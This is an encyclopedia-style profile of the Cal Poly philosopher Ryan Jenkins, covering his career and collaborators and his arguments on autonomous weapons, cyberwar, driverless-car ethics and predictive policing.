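# Ryan Jenkins, philosopher of emerging technology at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo

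## Education, career, collaborators and edited books

Ryan Jenkins is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. He works on the ethics of new technologies, especially military ones and artificial intelligence. He has written about autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack), cyberwar, driverless cars and software that forecasts crime. He is associate director of Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks, ethics and social effects of new technologies. He has co-written much of his work and co-edited three books for Oxford University Press.

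According to his Cal Poly department page, *Ryan Jenkins*, his research focuses on the potential of emerging technologies to "enable or encumber meaningful human lives". The page lists his other fields as social and political philosophy, the philosophy of fascism, and normative ethics, especially consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on its consequences.

Jenkins's interest in consequentialism helps readers understand his work on weapons. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, since machines don't get tired or vengeful. Jenkins is willing to suppose that this is true and then look for what might still be wrong. He did this in an interview with Tanner for *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, a 2021 feature for Cal Poly's magazine, saying that even then it would be very hard to overcome "that deep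 sense of unease".

### Education and posts

Jenkins earned a BA in philosophy at Florida State University, where he joined the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, and a PhD in philosophy at the University of Colorado Boulder. He received the doctorate in 2014, according to *Ryan Jenkins*, a profile from the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology in Prague, with which he is affiliated.

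Jenkins was publishing before he finished his PhD. His paper on the malicious software Stuxnet came out in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2013, and he presented it that April at the US Air Force Academy. According to an early Cal Poly profile, he was in Geneva in May 2014 for a Red Cross workshop on cyberwar and humanitarian law. That November he gave a public lecture at Colorado called "Don't Fear the Reapers: A Moral Argument for Drone Strikes". (The Reaper is an armed drone flown remotely by a human pilot.) He evidently did not oppose all military technology when he started working on it.

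He began teaching at Cal Poly in January 2015. The month comes from his *Author profile* on E-IR, an international relations website that published an article of his in July 2014. According to the profile, he already had his PhD and was due to start "in January". He also joined the ethics group in 2015, as Impact Magazine's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* (2021) confirms. In 2017 he was an assistant professor and a senior fellow of the group, and by 2021 he was an associate professor.

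The department page lists him as a full professor, associate chair of the department and lead adviser to its philosophy majors, but it's less clear when he was promoted to full professor. The slides for Cal Poly College of Liberal Arts' *Fall Conference 2025* (2025) list him as "Professor" among the award winners and "Associate Professor" among the recipients of small grants, for a project on generative AI in film, television and video games. His name is not among the promotions for 2025–26 on those slides, for 2024–25 in the college's *CLA Shoutouts* (2024) or for 2026–27 in its *2026 Fall Conference* (2026). Perhaps he was promoted before 2024 and some sources still use his old title, as Cal Poly's directory of experts does.

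His college gave him its Early Career Award for Achievement in Scholarship in spring 2021. In 2025 he won the Cal Poly Academic Senate's Distinguished Scholarship Award, which recognizes work done primarily at Cal Poly by faculty in any discipline. The other two winners for 2024–25 came from kinesiology and biomedical engineering.

Jenkins is also affiliated with the Karel Čapek Center and with Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). He is a former member of the TechEthics Ad Hoc committee of the IEEE, the professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, and a former co-chair of the Robot Ethics Technical Committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society.

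Jenkins has taught a course on the philosophy of technology at Cal Poly, and he is the lecturer for Wi-Phi's *Emerging Technologies*, a set of ten video lessons for a general audience. The first lesson challenges the idea that technologies are neutral tools that people use well or badly. Jenkins concedes that the person using a tool is the more obvious target for praise or blame, but he argues that people's priorities and beliefs also help determine which technologies get made, why, and for whom, so those choices are built into a tool before anyone uses it. His example is Google's search engine, whose designers had to decide what counts as a good result. The remaining lessons apply the point to particular cases, including online hate speech, humanoid robots, drones, predictive policing and the automation of work.

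### The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group

The group began in Cal Poly's philosophy department in 2007, with Patrick Lin as founder and director. It first studied nanotechnology, which led to work on human enhancement and then on robots, military technology, cyberwar, policing and outer space. In 2021 Impact Magazine, published by a college at Cal Poly, counted six to eight core researchers and called the group the largest cluster of technology ethicists in North America, but gave no figures for other groups.

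Outside grants for individual projects fund many of the studies. Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* lists fourteen of Lin's selected grants, running from 2006 to 2026. The National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research, gave six, for work on topics from nanotechnology to robot cooks. Three came from the US military: two from the Office of Naval Research for work on autonomous military robots between 2007 and 2009, and one from the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office for assessing the risks of military AI, from 2024 to 2026. The other funders include the Greenwall Foundation (a medical-ethics charity), Sony and Stanford's engineering school. Some of the money for the group's work on weapons thus came from the military, the institution under study, though that alone is no evidence that the funding changed the conclusions.

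The reports mostly survey topics that few ethicists have studied. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's list includes *Ethics of Human Enhancement: 25 Questions & Answers*, *Ethics of Hacking Back: 6 Arguments from Armed Conflict to Zombies* (on whether the victim of a cyberattack may strike back) and *Outer Space Cyberattacks: Generating Novel Scenarios to Avoid Surprise*. Lin told Tanner that the group is often among the first to survey a field, and that doing so frames a research agenda for others. This approach leaves the detailed work to later researchers. The group also ran Jenkins's projects on policing and driverless cars, where it studied the subjects for longer.

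Jenkins wants engineers to deliberate about ethics as they develop a product. Speaking to Impact Magazine, he criticized the checklist that a company runs through just before it markets "what you were going to market anyway". He told Tanner that a lot of what Silicon Valley sells as ethics is "fool's gold", because companies have an incentive to fake it.

### Collaborators

Lin held a postdoctoral post at Dartmouth before joining Cal Poly's ethics work, and later held an ethics fellowship at the US Naval Academy. He and Jenkins co-edited *Robot Ethics 2.0* and worked together on the predictive policing project. Lin won the university's scholarship award in 2016–17, eight years before Jenkins did.

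Keith Abney, a senior lecturer in the same department, was in the group when it started. He writes on robots, war, astronauts and moral status, and was the third editor of *Robot Ethics 2.0*. He, Jenkins and Zach Rentz wrote "Big Brother Goes to School", a paper in the journal *Techné* on how universities should use surveillance technology during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The philosopher Duncan Purves is Jenkins's most frequent co-author in the early papers. They gave a talk in 2014 on right intention, the requirement that those who fight act for morally acceptable reasons. Their papers on autonomous weapons and on moral deliberation in AI followed in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 they wrote a chapter on robots with Brian Talbot.

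The 2015 paper had a third author, Bradley Jay Strawser. According to his biography at Barnes & Noble, he taught philosophy in the Defense Analysis Department of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey and had edited a book on drones, *Killing by Remote Control* (2013). Strawser also co-edited the 2014 anthology that reprinted Jenkins's Stuxnet paper and *Binary Bullets*, a 2016 collection on cyberwar with a chapter by Jenkins. Jenkins and Strawser then edited *Who Should Die?* with Michael Robillard, a philosopher who had served in the Iraq war.

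Jenkins's more recent collaborators include Daniel Story, a colleague at Cal Poly. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a 2023 paper by the two on the ethics of deepfake pornography.

### The edited books

*Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence* came out in September 2017. It succeeds *Robot Ethics*, which Lin, Abney and the roboticist George Bekey edited for MIT Press without Jenkins; PhilPeople dates that book to 2011. According to Oxford University Press, the new book's editors wanted to move the main case study from military robots to driverless cars, which raise questions of liability, psychology and trust all at once. They also wanted contributors from more disciplines and countries, because robot ethics was no longer the concern of a handful of scholars.

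The result has twenty-four chapters in four equal parts.

| Part | Representative chapters |
| --- | --- |
| Moral and legal responsibility | Jason Millar on "ethics settings" for driverless cars; Jeffrey Gurney on holding them to the standard of a reasonable driver |
| Trust and human-robot interactions | Alexis Elder on robot friends for autistic children; Kate Darling on treating robots as if they were people |
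| Applications, "from love to war" | Leonard Kahn on whether military robots make combat more likely; Talbot, Jenkins and Purves on when robots should do the wrong thing |
| The future of AI and robotics | Steve Petersen on superintelligence; Shannon Vallor and Bekey on robots that learn for themselves |

In *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a warm review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, the reviewer found the authors "concerned but not alarmist". The reviewer particularly praised Darling's chapter for treating whether robots should be humanlike as partly an empirical question. One answer is unlikely to suit all robots. Giving a robot a personality is probably a mistake if soldiers grow so fond of it that they risk their lives to save it, but the same design may put a hospital patient at ease.

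The reviewer also called the chapter by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves "philosophically rich". The three argue that robots are not really moral agents, so the right ethics for a robot is consequentialist. But they say this doesn't mean that people, who are moral agents, may build such robots. The review is short and raises no objection to either step, so it is better evidence of how the book was received than of whether its arguments hold.

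*Who Should Die? The Ethics of Killing in War* is the only one of the three volumes without a technology in its title. It belongs to just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when people may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how they may fight in it (*jus in bello*). The traditional view treats these questions as strictly separate, so a soldier who takes part in an unjust invasion has the same permissions as a soldier who resists it. Both may kill enemy soldiers but may not target civilians.

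Jeff McMahan attacked this separation in *Killing in War*, a book that The Mises Review's *Killing in War, by Jeff McMahan* (2009) described as "genuinely revolutionary". McMahan denies that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals. He argues that those who fight for an unjust cause are not justified in doing so and are generally not fully excused. He also denies that the line between legitimate and illegitimate targets is the line between soldiers and civilians. In a review of McMahan, Rocheleau explained that the older view has a practical advantage because it marks a clear boundary between war and murder, and so permits combat while making it less destructive.

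Roughly, people are liable to attack when they have lost their right against it through their own conduct, so that an attacker who harms them does not wrong them. If McMahan is right, wearing a uniform is not enough to make someone liable, and some people who don't wear one may be liable. *Who Should Die?* (Jenkins, Robillard and Strawser 2018), a book of about 240 pages, brought together recent accounts of liability, along with work on rights and on selective conscientious objection, which means refusing to serve in a particular war while being willing to serve in others. Such objection becomes a pressing matter once one accepts that soldiers can do wrong merely by fighting on the wrong side.

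Jenkins and colleagues published *Who Should Die?* on 21 December 2017 with a copyright date of 2018, so library records and publication lists disagree about its date. P. Rutland's verdict in the library magazine *CHOICE*, reprinted by the bookseller Abbey's, was "Recommended". Davidovic (2020) published a six-page review in the journal *Essays in Philosophy*.

The third book, *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond*, was published in 2022. The Philosophie.ch page *Ryan Jenkins* lists David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek as his co-editors. The trolley problem is a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for driverless cars, the car might have to either hit a child in the street or swerve into a pole, killing its passenger.

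The book's title is close to that of a June 2019 conference at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, "Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: Beyond the Trolley Problem", and the book probably grew out of it. Lin spoke there about algorithmic bias in driverless cars. Jenkins's own lesson on the subject for Wi-Phi covers whether the benefits of driverless cars will go mainly to people who are already rich, and how much say the public should have over the industry. Its outline doesn't include the trolley problem.

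## Autonomous weapons and cyberwar, from 2013

### Two papers on cyberwar

Jenkins's 2013 paper, "Is Stuxnet Physical? Does It Matter?", is about the malicious software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. Several writers had worried that this covers only physical force and that software isn't physical, so one state could attack another with software without breaking the rule. Jenkins argues that software is physical. Each copy of Stuxnet is located on a particular machine and makes things happen there, which is very strong evidence that it is physical. He then argues that the question is irrelevant to the ethics of the attack, because the attack had undeniably physical effects.

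The paper leaves open whether the attack was justified, but Jenkins was hopeful about weapons of this kind. Stuxnet spread to many computers its makers weren't targeting, but it was unclear whether it damaged any of them, and an air strike on the same site would probably have killed people. He went further in "Cyberwarfare as Ideal War" (2016), arguing that cyberwar could be a morally ideal form of war. The main reason is precision. If a cyberweapon can disable a military target without harming civilians, an attacker should prefer it to a bomb that does the same job. The strength of this argument depends on how often real cyberweapons stay on target, and Stuxnet's spread is a reason for some caution.

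### The responsibility gap

The same reasoning should favor autonomous weapons if they too would kill fewer civilians than the alternative. Jenkins wrote about them in "The Ethics of Killer Robots", a July 2014 article that E-IR summarized as weighing clear advantages against moral concerns that are "powerful, but somewhat nebulous". A year later, he and two co-authors tried to make those concerns precise.

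Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought people were right to feel uneasy about autonomous weapons but that the usual arguments against them were weak. They had in mind machines more advanced than any then in use but still narrow, able to choose targets well but not to play chess or hold a conversation. Strawser had earlier argued that commanders shouldn't expose their people to deadly risks that do nothing for the mission, and all three found the matching argument for autonomous weapons compelling. So they wanted an objection that better engineering couldn't remove, which ruled out relying only on robots' inability to tell soldiers from civilians.

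The best-known objection to autonomous weapons was the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied to them in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, sets out his argument. Sparrow holds that a state may wage war only if it can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths it causes. He argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, because neither made the decision, and pointless to blame the machine, because it isn't a moral agent. Since nobody else could plausibly be held responsible, he concludes that states may not use such weapons.

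Purves and colleagues reply that Sparrow's argument loses its force against a weapon that never makes mistakes. If the weapon never kills anyone it shouldn't, they see no clear reason why it would matter that nobody could answer for such a killing. This seems right about war crimes, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow's premise, which requires someone to be responsible for every death, including the lawful ones. They also point out a previously undiscussed counterpart, a "merit gap", in which a robot does something admirable and there is no one to praise. That seems much less troubling, and they wonder whether people are inconsistent about how much agency they attribute to machines.

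Other critics challenge the responsibility gap directly. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons on just war theory's own terms, without counting lives saved, and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that people's existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing.

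### Moral judgment and rules

Purves and colleagues begin their own case in the 2015 paper by arguing that no one can build a moral robot by writing down the rules of morality and having the machine apply them. They argue that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, gives the right answer in every situation, because someone has to judge whether a rule covers the case at hand and which rule should take priority when two conflict. They find a role for this kind of judgment in Mill's utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and W. D. Ross's theory of competing duties, so the claim doesn't depend on one school of ethics.

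They say that judgment might require moral imagination, an ability to see certain facts as morally important, or moral experiences that feel a certain way. It might also require going back and forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles, adjusting each until they fit, as many philosophers do. They think a robot can't do any of this, even in principle, so a robot that follows rules will make moral mistakes even when it has all the facts.

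But soldiers also make empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical mistakes, such as knowing what to do but reacting a moment too late, perhaps from exhaustion. Machines could well make far fewer of both, since they can take in more information and act on it faster. A weapon with poor moral judgment might therefore still have a better record than a tired young soldier, and the authors accept that this could make the weapon preferable.

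The argument about rules is also weaker against a system that learns from examples than against a robot with a hand-written moral code. Nobody has to write down a code for a system that learns, so the fact that nobody can do so doesn't show that the system will get cases wrong. The remaining claim, that judgment requires abilities no machine could have, is mainly about what goes on inside the machine, and it's hard to infer from it which targets the machine would choose.

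### Acting for the right reasons

The paper's second objection avoids this difficulty by granting the machine a perfect record. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states. On one view these are beliefs and desires, and on another they are attitudes of treating something as a reason.
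3. A machine has no such states.
4. So a machine can't act for the right reasons, and there is something wrong with leaving such decisions to it, however well it chooses.

Just war theory requires right intention, but the requirement traditionally applies to the decision to go to war, which is made by politicians rather than robots. The authors extend it to the conduct of individual soldiers. They cite Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about the state of mind in which a soldier kills, and the contemporary philosopher Thomas Nagel.

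The argument relies heavily on two imagined soldiers. One is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but doesn't see the harm as a reason to hold back. His country is fighting a just war against an invader. He enlists, perhaps because he likes following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers while obeying all the rules about whom he may attack and how much force he may use. The other soldier is a racist who has long wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists because the invaders belong to that group, and he too kills only people whom the rules permit him to kill.

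The authors expect readers to feel that sending either man to fight is wrong, even if he obeys the rules and the war is just. The only thing left to object to is his reasons. The sociopath is more like a robot than the racist is, because he doesn't act for moral reasons at all, whereas the racist acts for terrible ones. The authors acknowledge that some sociopaths get into real armies because they are hard to screen out. But they think it would be much worse for a state to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight, and that a state that relied on autonomous weapons would be doing something similar.

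These cases produce unease, but it's less clear that they isolate its cause. In real life, a racist with a rifle is likely to break the rules as soon as nobody is watching. The example stipulates that he won't, but readers may still react to that danger, which a reliable robot wouldn't pose.

Critics can also use the comparison with human soldiers against the authors. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, considering reasons alone, a weapon that can't act for wrong reasons is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but might not. Only an idealized army would be better than the machine in this respect. Jenkins came to accept much of this argument. Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone concerned about motives should welcome robots.

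### Why the authors didn't call for a ban

Purves and colleagues call their reason against autonomous weapons *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using them but other reasons can outweigh it. They explicitly deny arguing for an absolute prohibition. If the weapons were significantly better than human soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes, it could be right to use them. The objection would still count against them even then, so it meets the authors' demand for an objection that engineering can't remove.

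Landmines are a test case for this objection. It would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because that landmine would choose whom to kill and do so without the right reasons. It doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't choose at all. The authors accept that the discriminating landmine has a moral defect that the ordinary one lacks, but they think this has to be weighed against its advantage over ordinary landmines, which blow up civilians.

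Driverless cars are a harder case for the authors, who don't want to condemn a technology that might save many lives. Part of their answer is again that the good can outweigh the bad. A driverless car is valuable because it makes fewer empirical and practical mistakes than a human driver, and it doesn't need to be a good moral judge. Another part is that an autonomous weapon's job is to decide whom to kill, while a car would face such a decision only in a rare emergency.

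Dombrovszki (2021) disagrees in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that almost every objection to autonomous weapons works equally well against driverless cars. He includes this one, because cars will sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too. He is right that the objection applies to cars, but since it is only *pro tanto*, it can do so without showing that using them is wrong. The authors do need the objection to weigh much less when such decisions are rare, which is plausible, though they can't say exactly how much less.

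### The exchange with Robert Sparrow

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes more to defenders of autonomous weapons than most critics do. He thinks robots are unlikely to fight insurgents in a city ethically for the foreseeable future. But he accepts that in submarine warfare or air combat, where there are few civilians, they might identify military targets reliably, perhaps more reliably than people, so his objection has to be about something other than accuracy.

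Sparrow finds it in Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which argues that even in war, whatever one person deliberately does to another must be aimed at him as a person. On this view, a soldier who shoots an enemy does so because that enemy is fighting, and recognizes that he would otherwise have to spare him. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship. He argues that when a robot picks the target, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

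Sparrow considers the obvious reply that the robot is only a tool and that the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometers away doesn't know whom it will kill, and whoever lays a landmine knows even less. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it's hard to see why a robot isn't. He therefore relies on convention instead, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people consider respectful. Mutilating corpses, for example, is a war crime even though the dead can't suffer. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and concludes that sending one against people treats them "like vermin". He admits that this is a weaker foundation than critics might want, but thinks it's enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons.

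Jenkins and Purves answered in the same journal, *Ethics and International Affairs*, under the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, so it can't matter morally. They add that if a state may send soldiers on a mission, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending robots, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. Nagel himself objected to fighting an enemy by way of its civilians' lives, which a weapon that spared civilians would avoid.

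Sparrow replied in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016). According to Ethics & International Affairs' *The Ethics of Autonomous Weapon Systems (aka Killer Robots)* (2016), he traced many of their objections to a deeper disagreement about whether it is useful to call some weapons *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He says in a note that using such a weapon is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives. Counting the civilians it spares therefore doesn't settle the matter. Skerker and colleagues later answered that the standard examples, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to the people they hit, and that autonomous weapons needn't be.

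Jenkins and Purves have the stronger argument about accepted weapons, where Sparrow had already conceded most of what they needed. Their reply to his point about convention is weaker. An army that mutilated corpses to frighten the enemy into an early surrender might save many lives, but it would still show disrespect. If sending a robot does express contempt for the soldiers it is sent to kill, reducing civilian deaths won't change that. The weak point in Sparrow's case is that he relies so much on public opinion, which could change as people get used to the weapons.

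### Whether the 2016 reply fits the 2015 paper

In 2015 Jenkins and Purves said that a landmine that chooses its victims is open to an objection that an ordinary landmine escapes. In a 2016 reply they denied that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in any morally important way. These claims are compatible, despite appearances, because the reply is about respect and the earlier paper is about reasons. A robot might show its targets no less respect than a cruise missile does and still be unable to act for the right reasons. That defect can be outweighed, so Jenkins and Purves can also consistently favor the robot when it would save civilians.

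Two of the reply's footnotes are harder to reconcile with the earlier paper. In one, Jenkins and Purves say that recent advances in machine learning have made worries about machine "understanding" moot. They cite AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. These machines outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing. The footnote largely gives up the 2015 paper's argument that a machine without moral judgment would make moral mistakes. It doesn't affect the right-reasons objection, which already assumes a perfect record. The footnote's inference is also shaky, because no rule determines whether an air strike killed too many civilians in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won.

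The other footnote concerns an argument by Strawser and Michael Robillard that societies exploit soldiers by making them carry moral burdens they are badly placed to bear. The 2015 paper warns readers not to conclude that machines should replace soldiers, but the 2016 reply says that replacing them could resolve the problem. Strawser co-wrote the first paper but not the second, so the difference may reflect the change of authors as much as any change of mind.

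### A contract between soldiers

Jenkins and Purves later tried a different objection, with Michael Skerker. They start from the view that a soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle doesn't wrong him, because soldiers on both sides can be treated as having given up, to one another, the right not to be attacked, so long as the attacker follows the rules of war. This is the traditional moral equality of combatants, which McMahan rejects.

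But a person can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, and the authors argue that a machine can't. It has no life or projects of its own to value, and no sense that it will die, so it can't appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it. Soldiers therefore haven't given machines permission to target them. An officer also can't pass his own permission on to a machine. The authors compare him to an accountant, who may look at a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. Guns and missiles don't raise this problem, because the person using them chooses the target.

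This version no longer depends on soldiers' actual motives. It requires only that they be able to act for moral reasons, as even a soldier who kills out of anger could have done. The authors also consider whether a robot sophisticated enough to obey the rules of war would have to understand morality, in which case soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. They think it would not, because a robot might match human soldiers just by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

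One limitation is that the argument relies on the moral equality of combatants, which the three authors don't try to defend. They aim to explain why people who accept that view find killer robots horrifying, but their argument gives followers of McMahan, who reject it, little reason to share that horror. One of the authors admits to not sharing it either, and considers death by robot no worse than death by terrorist. The authors take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives that robots might save.

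### Public arguments and the treaty debate

Jenkins takes up the same problem in his lessons for Wireless Philosophy (Wi-Phi). In the video *Should We Use Killer Robots to Fight Our Wars?*, he asks whether the military advantages of autonomous weapons would make them a force for good, or whether soldiers who follow rules without empathy or moral judgment would be "a bridge too far". The video's description leaves the question open. Wi-Phi's accompanying quiz includes a question about the sense in which the sociopathic soldier resembles a killer robot.

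Sparrow also returned to the subject in the essay *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle widens the topic from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations.

The treaty Jenkins wanted in 2016 was still under discussion ten years later. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross renewed a joint appeal for binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). They asked for a mix of bans and restrictions, which is easier to reconcile with Jenkins's position than a blanket ban would be. They called a conference due in Geneva that November the "clearest path available" to such rules.

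## Driverless cars and predictive policing, 2016 to 2025

### Driverless cars

In their 2015 paper on weapons, Jenkins and his co-authors treated a driverless car's life-and-death choices as rare emergencies. Philosophers often discuss such emergencies as versions of the trolley problem, asking whether a car's software may redirect harm from some people to others when a crash is unavoidable.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016), a policy paper for the think tank New America, Jenkins started from a presumption in favor of driverless cars. Crashes were killing 30,000 to 35,000 people a year in the United States, driver error accounted for around 94% of crashes, and a computer doesn't get sleepy, distracted or angry. (This doesn't mean that driverless cars would prevent 94% of crashes, since software makes errors too.) But he warned against expecting perfection. Software sometimes fails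 catastrophically, as Tesla's Autopilot did in May 2016, and manufacturers can't test a car in every situation it will meet because they can't predict them all.

He therefore urged everyone involved to think carefully about what a car must be able to do before it is allowed on the road, and whether being safer than a human driver is enough. If driverless cars cut road deaths from 32,000 a year to 16,000, some of the 16,000 who still died would be people whom a human driver would never have hit. Jenkins asked whether their deaths should worry us. A consequentialist can answer that far more people would be alive, but Jenkins was looking for something broader, an "overlapping consensus" among philosophers, lawyers and manufacturers.

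He later joined a ten-person team that tried to make progress on such questions by using real crashes instead of imagined ones. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data*, combined crash data with ethical theory, an approach they called the Data-Theories Method. They modeled three scenarios in which a driverless car faces a risk on the road and worked out the car's options in each. They then asked what the car should do under different philosophical views about partiality, the degree to which one may favor one's own interests. For a car, this presumably means how far it may put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's.

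An invented example shows why data might help. A car can brake hard behind a stopped truck or swerve toward a motorcyclist. In the classroom version, braking is certain to kill the passenger and swerving is certain to kill the motorcyclist, so a view that lets people favor themselves conflicts with a strictly impartial one. If braking instead carried a 2% risk of death for the passenger and swerving a 30% risk for the motorcyclist, braking would probably be right on both views.

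This is close to one of the team's conclusions, that knowing more about a car's options and their consequences can reduce disagreement between ethical theories. They also concluded that people's reactions to thought experiments may differ from their preferences once they know the real risks. And they argued that engineers shouldn't simply copy the most ethical human driver, because a driverless car may have options that no human driver has. Their method has a weakness here, because crash records mostly describe cars driven by people and so are likely to be least informative about the options that only a computer has. The team presented the work as a proof of principle, and data alone can't determine how much partiality is acceptable when the risks to two people are similar.

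### The predictive policing project

Predictive policing uses data and algorithms to forecast crime, usually where and when it is likely, so that police can patrol there. Some systems, such as Chicago's "Heat List", have instead flagged individuals. Jenkins began a large project on the subject in 2019, as principal investigator on National Science Foundation award 1917707, which paid Cal Poly $240,336 over three years. The University of Florida's *Dr. Purves Awarded NSF Grant to Study Ethics of Predictive Policing* put the university's share at $269,610, for a total of $509,946. Duncan Purves led the work at Florida, and Patrick Lin and Keith Abney joined Jenkins at Cal Poly.

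The grant paid for a study of the main criticisms of predictive policing: that it repeats racially biased patterns of policing, adds to the burdens on marginalized communities and infringes people's liberties. The researchers also promised practical recommendations. Jenkins said in Cal Poly's *Philosophy Professor Awarded Grant to Study Predictive Policing* that he aimed to relieve some of the distrust these tools might cause, since distrust "makes it harder for police to do their jobs".

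The first report, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Predictive Policing: A Roadmap for Research*, came out in September 2020. Its 30 pages set out open questions, with sections for developers, police and policymakers. More than 60 US police departments were using predictive policing by then, according to Cal Poly's *Should Police Be Able to Predict Crime?*, yet Purves was surprised at how little some of the questions had been studied.

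Some cities were already abandoning predictive policing. In *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Davis, Purves and colleagues (2022) recount that the Los Angeles Police Department ended its decade-long experiment with the program PredPol in spring 2020. Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

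The second report, *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins 2023), was about 90 pages long and gave much more specific advice. It drew on a two-day workshop held in June 2022 with Northwestern's support. "Place-based algorithmic patrol management" refers to software that assigns patrols to places rather than to named people. Purves and Jenkins preferred this term to "predictive policing", which covers several technologies and which people mostly use as a criticism.

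They begin with the core goal of policing, which is to prevent crime and disorder, ideally by deterrence. Police must pursue this goal while respecting constitutional rights and remaining legitimate. To be legitimate, they must also be reasonably competent, cause no more harm than they prevent, enforce the law equally across racial groups, and keep the public's trust. A patrol system that sends officers to the right places could therefore still fail, for example by encouraging them to use force where a conversation would do.

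Much of the practical advice follows from this. Departments should decide how they will measure a system's effects, including its effects on trust, when they introduce it, and they should ask residents about their priorities before choosing technology. In an interview with Peña in *Predicting Crime*, Jenkins added that developers should avoid forecasting "nuisance crimes" such as loitering, drug possession and public intoxication, because past enforcement fell disproportionately on communities of color and the records probably reflect that. He also wanted the software to show officers why it was sending them somewhere. An officer who knows only that a computer picked the block may arrive expecting to catch a criminal, but one who knows about a string of burglaries can remind residents to close their garage doors.

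Purves and Jenkins declined to recommend either legislation or a moratorium because they considered place-based policing "here to stay". The decisions in Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Oakland had already given reason to doubt that claim. However, they said their advice was consistent with a moratorium, and that if police and developers couldn't meet their standards, it might be wrong for police to use the systems at all.

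The authors are less convincing on how to test whether the systems work. They wrote that a randomized trial would amount to an experiment on a community and would "certainly not pass" ethical review, although they cited trials that researchers had already run. Within months, they called for more such trials in a paper with three other authors. The later position seems better, because the results of existing studies conflict on whether software-directed patrols reduce crime more than older methods do.

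### The backfire objection

Jenkins's most distinctive contribution to this debate is an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate and unbiased system. It grew out of a general view of technology he set out in a June 2020 essay, *Winning the Battle, Losing the War*. He argued that a technology can succeed at its immediate task while undermining the larger project the task was meant to serve. Cars, for instance, got people where they were going but undermined closeness and community. He thought people miss such effects because they judge a technology one use at a time rather than as a long-term policy.

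In *Technological Disruption and the Backfire Objection to Predictive Policing*, Jenkins argued that predictive policing could leave a department worse at preventing crime in the long run. Police depend on the public to report crimes and cooperate in other ways, and people cooperate less when they don't trust the police. If residents find predictive policing threatening, a department that adopts it may place its patrols better but lose cooperation. Jenkins presented the argument in an online talk at Cal Poly Pomona in October 2020.

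According to this objection, public attitudes matter morally because of what they lead people to do, whether or not the public is right. Even a strict consequentialist can accept that reason. Robert Sparrow had instead argued that public hostility to killer robots is part of what makes them disrespectful, and Jenkins and Purves rejected his conclusion.

It also means that the argument depends on the empirical claim that adopting these systems reduces trust so much that the lost cooperation outweighs the crime they prevent. Purves and Jenkins cite Tyler and Huo (2002) and Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), who provide decent support for the link between trust and cooperation. There is much less support for the claim that the software lowers trust. Jenkins's example is Los Angeles, where a grassroots movement told the police that it didn't trust their software and demanded that they stop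 using it. That shows that the software can become a focus of distrust, but the campaigners may have distrusted the department already, and the episode doesn't show that anyone stopped reporting crimes.

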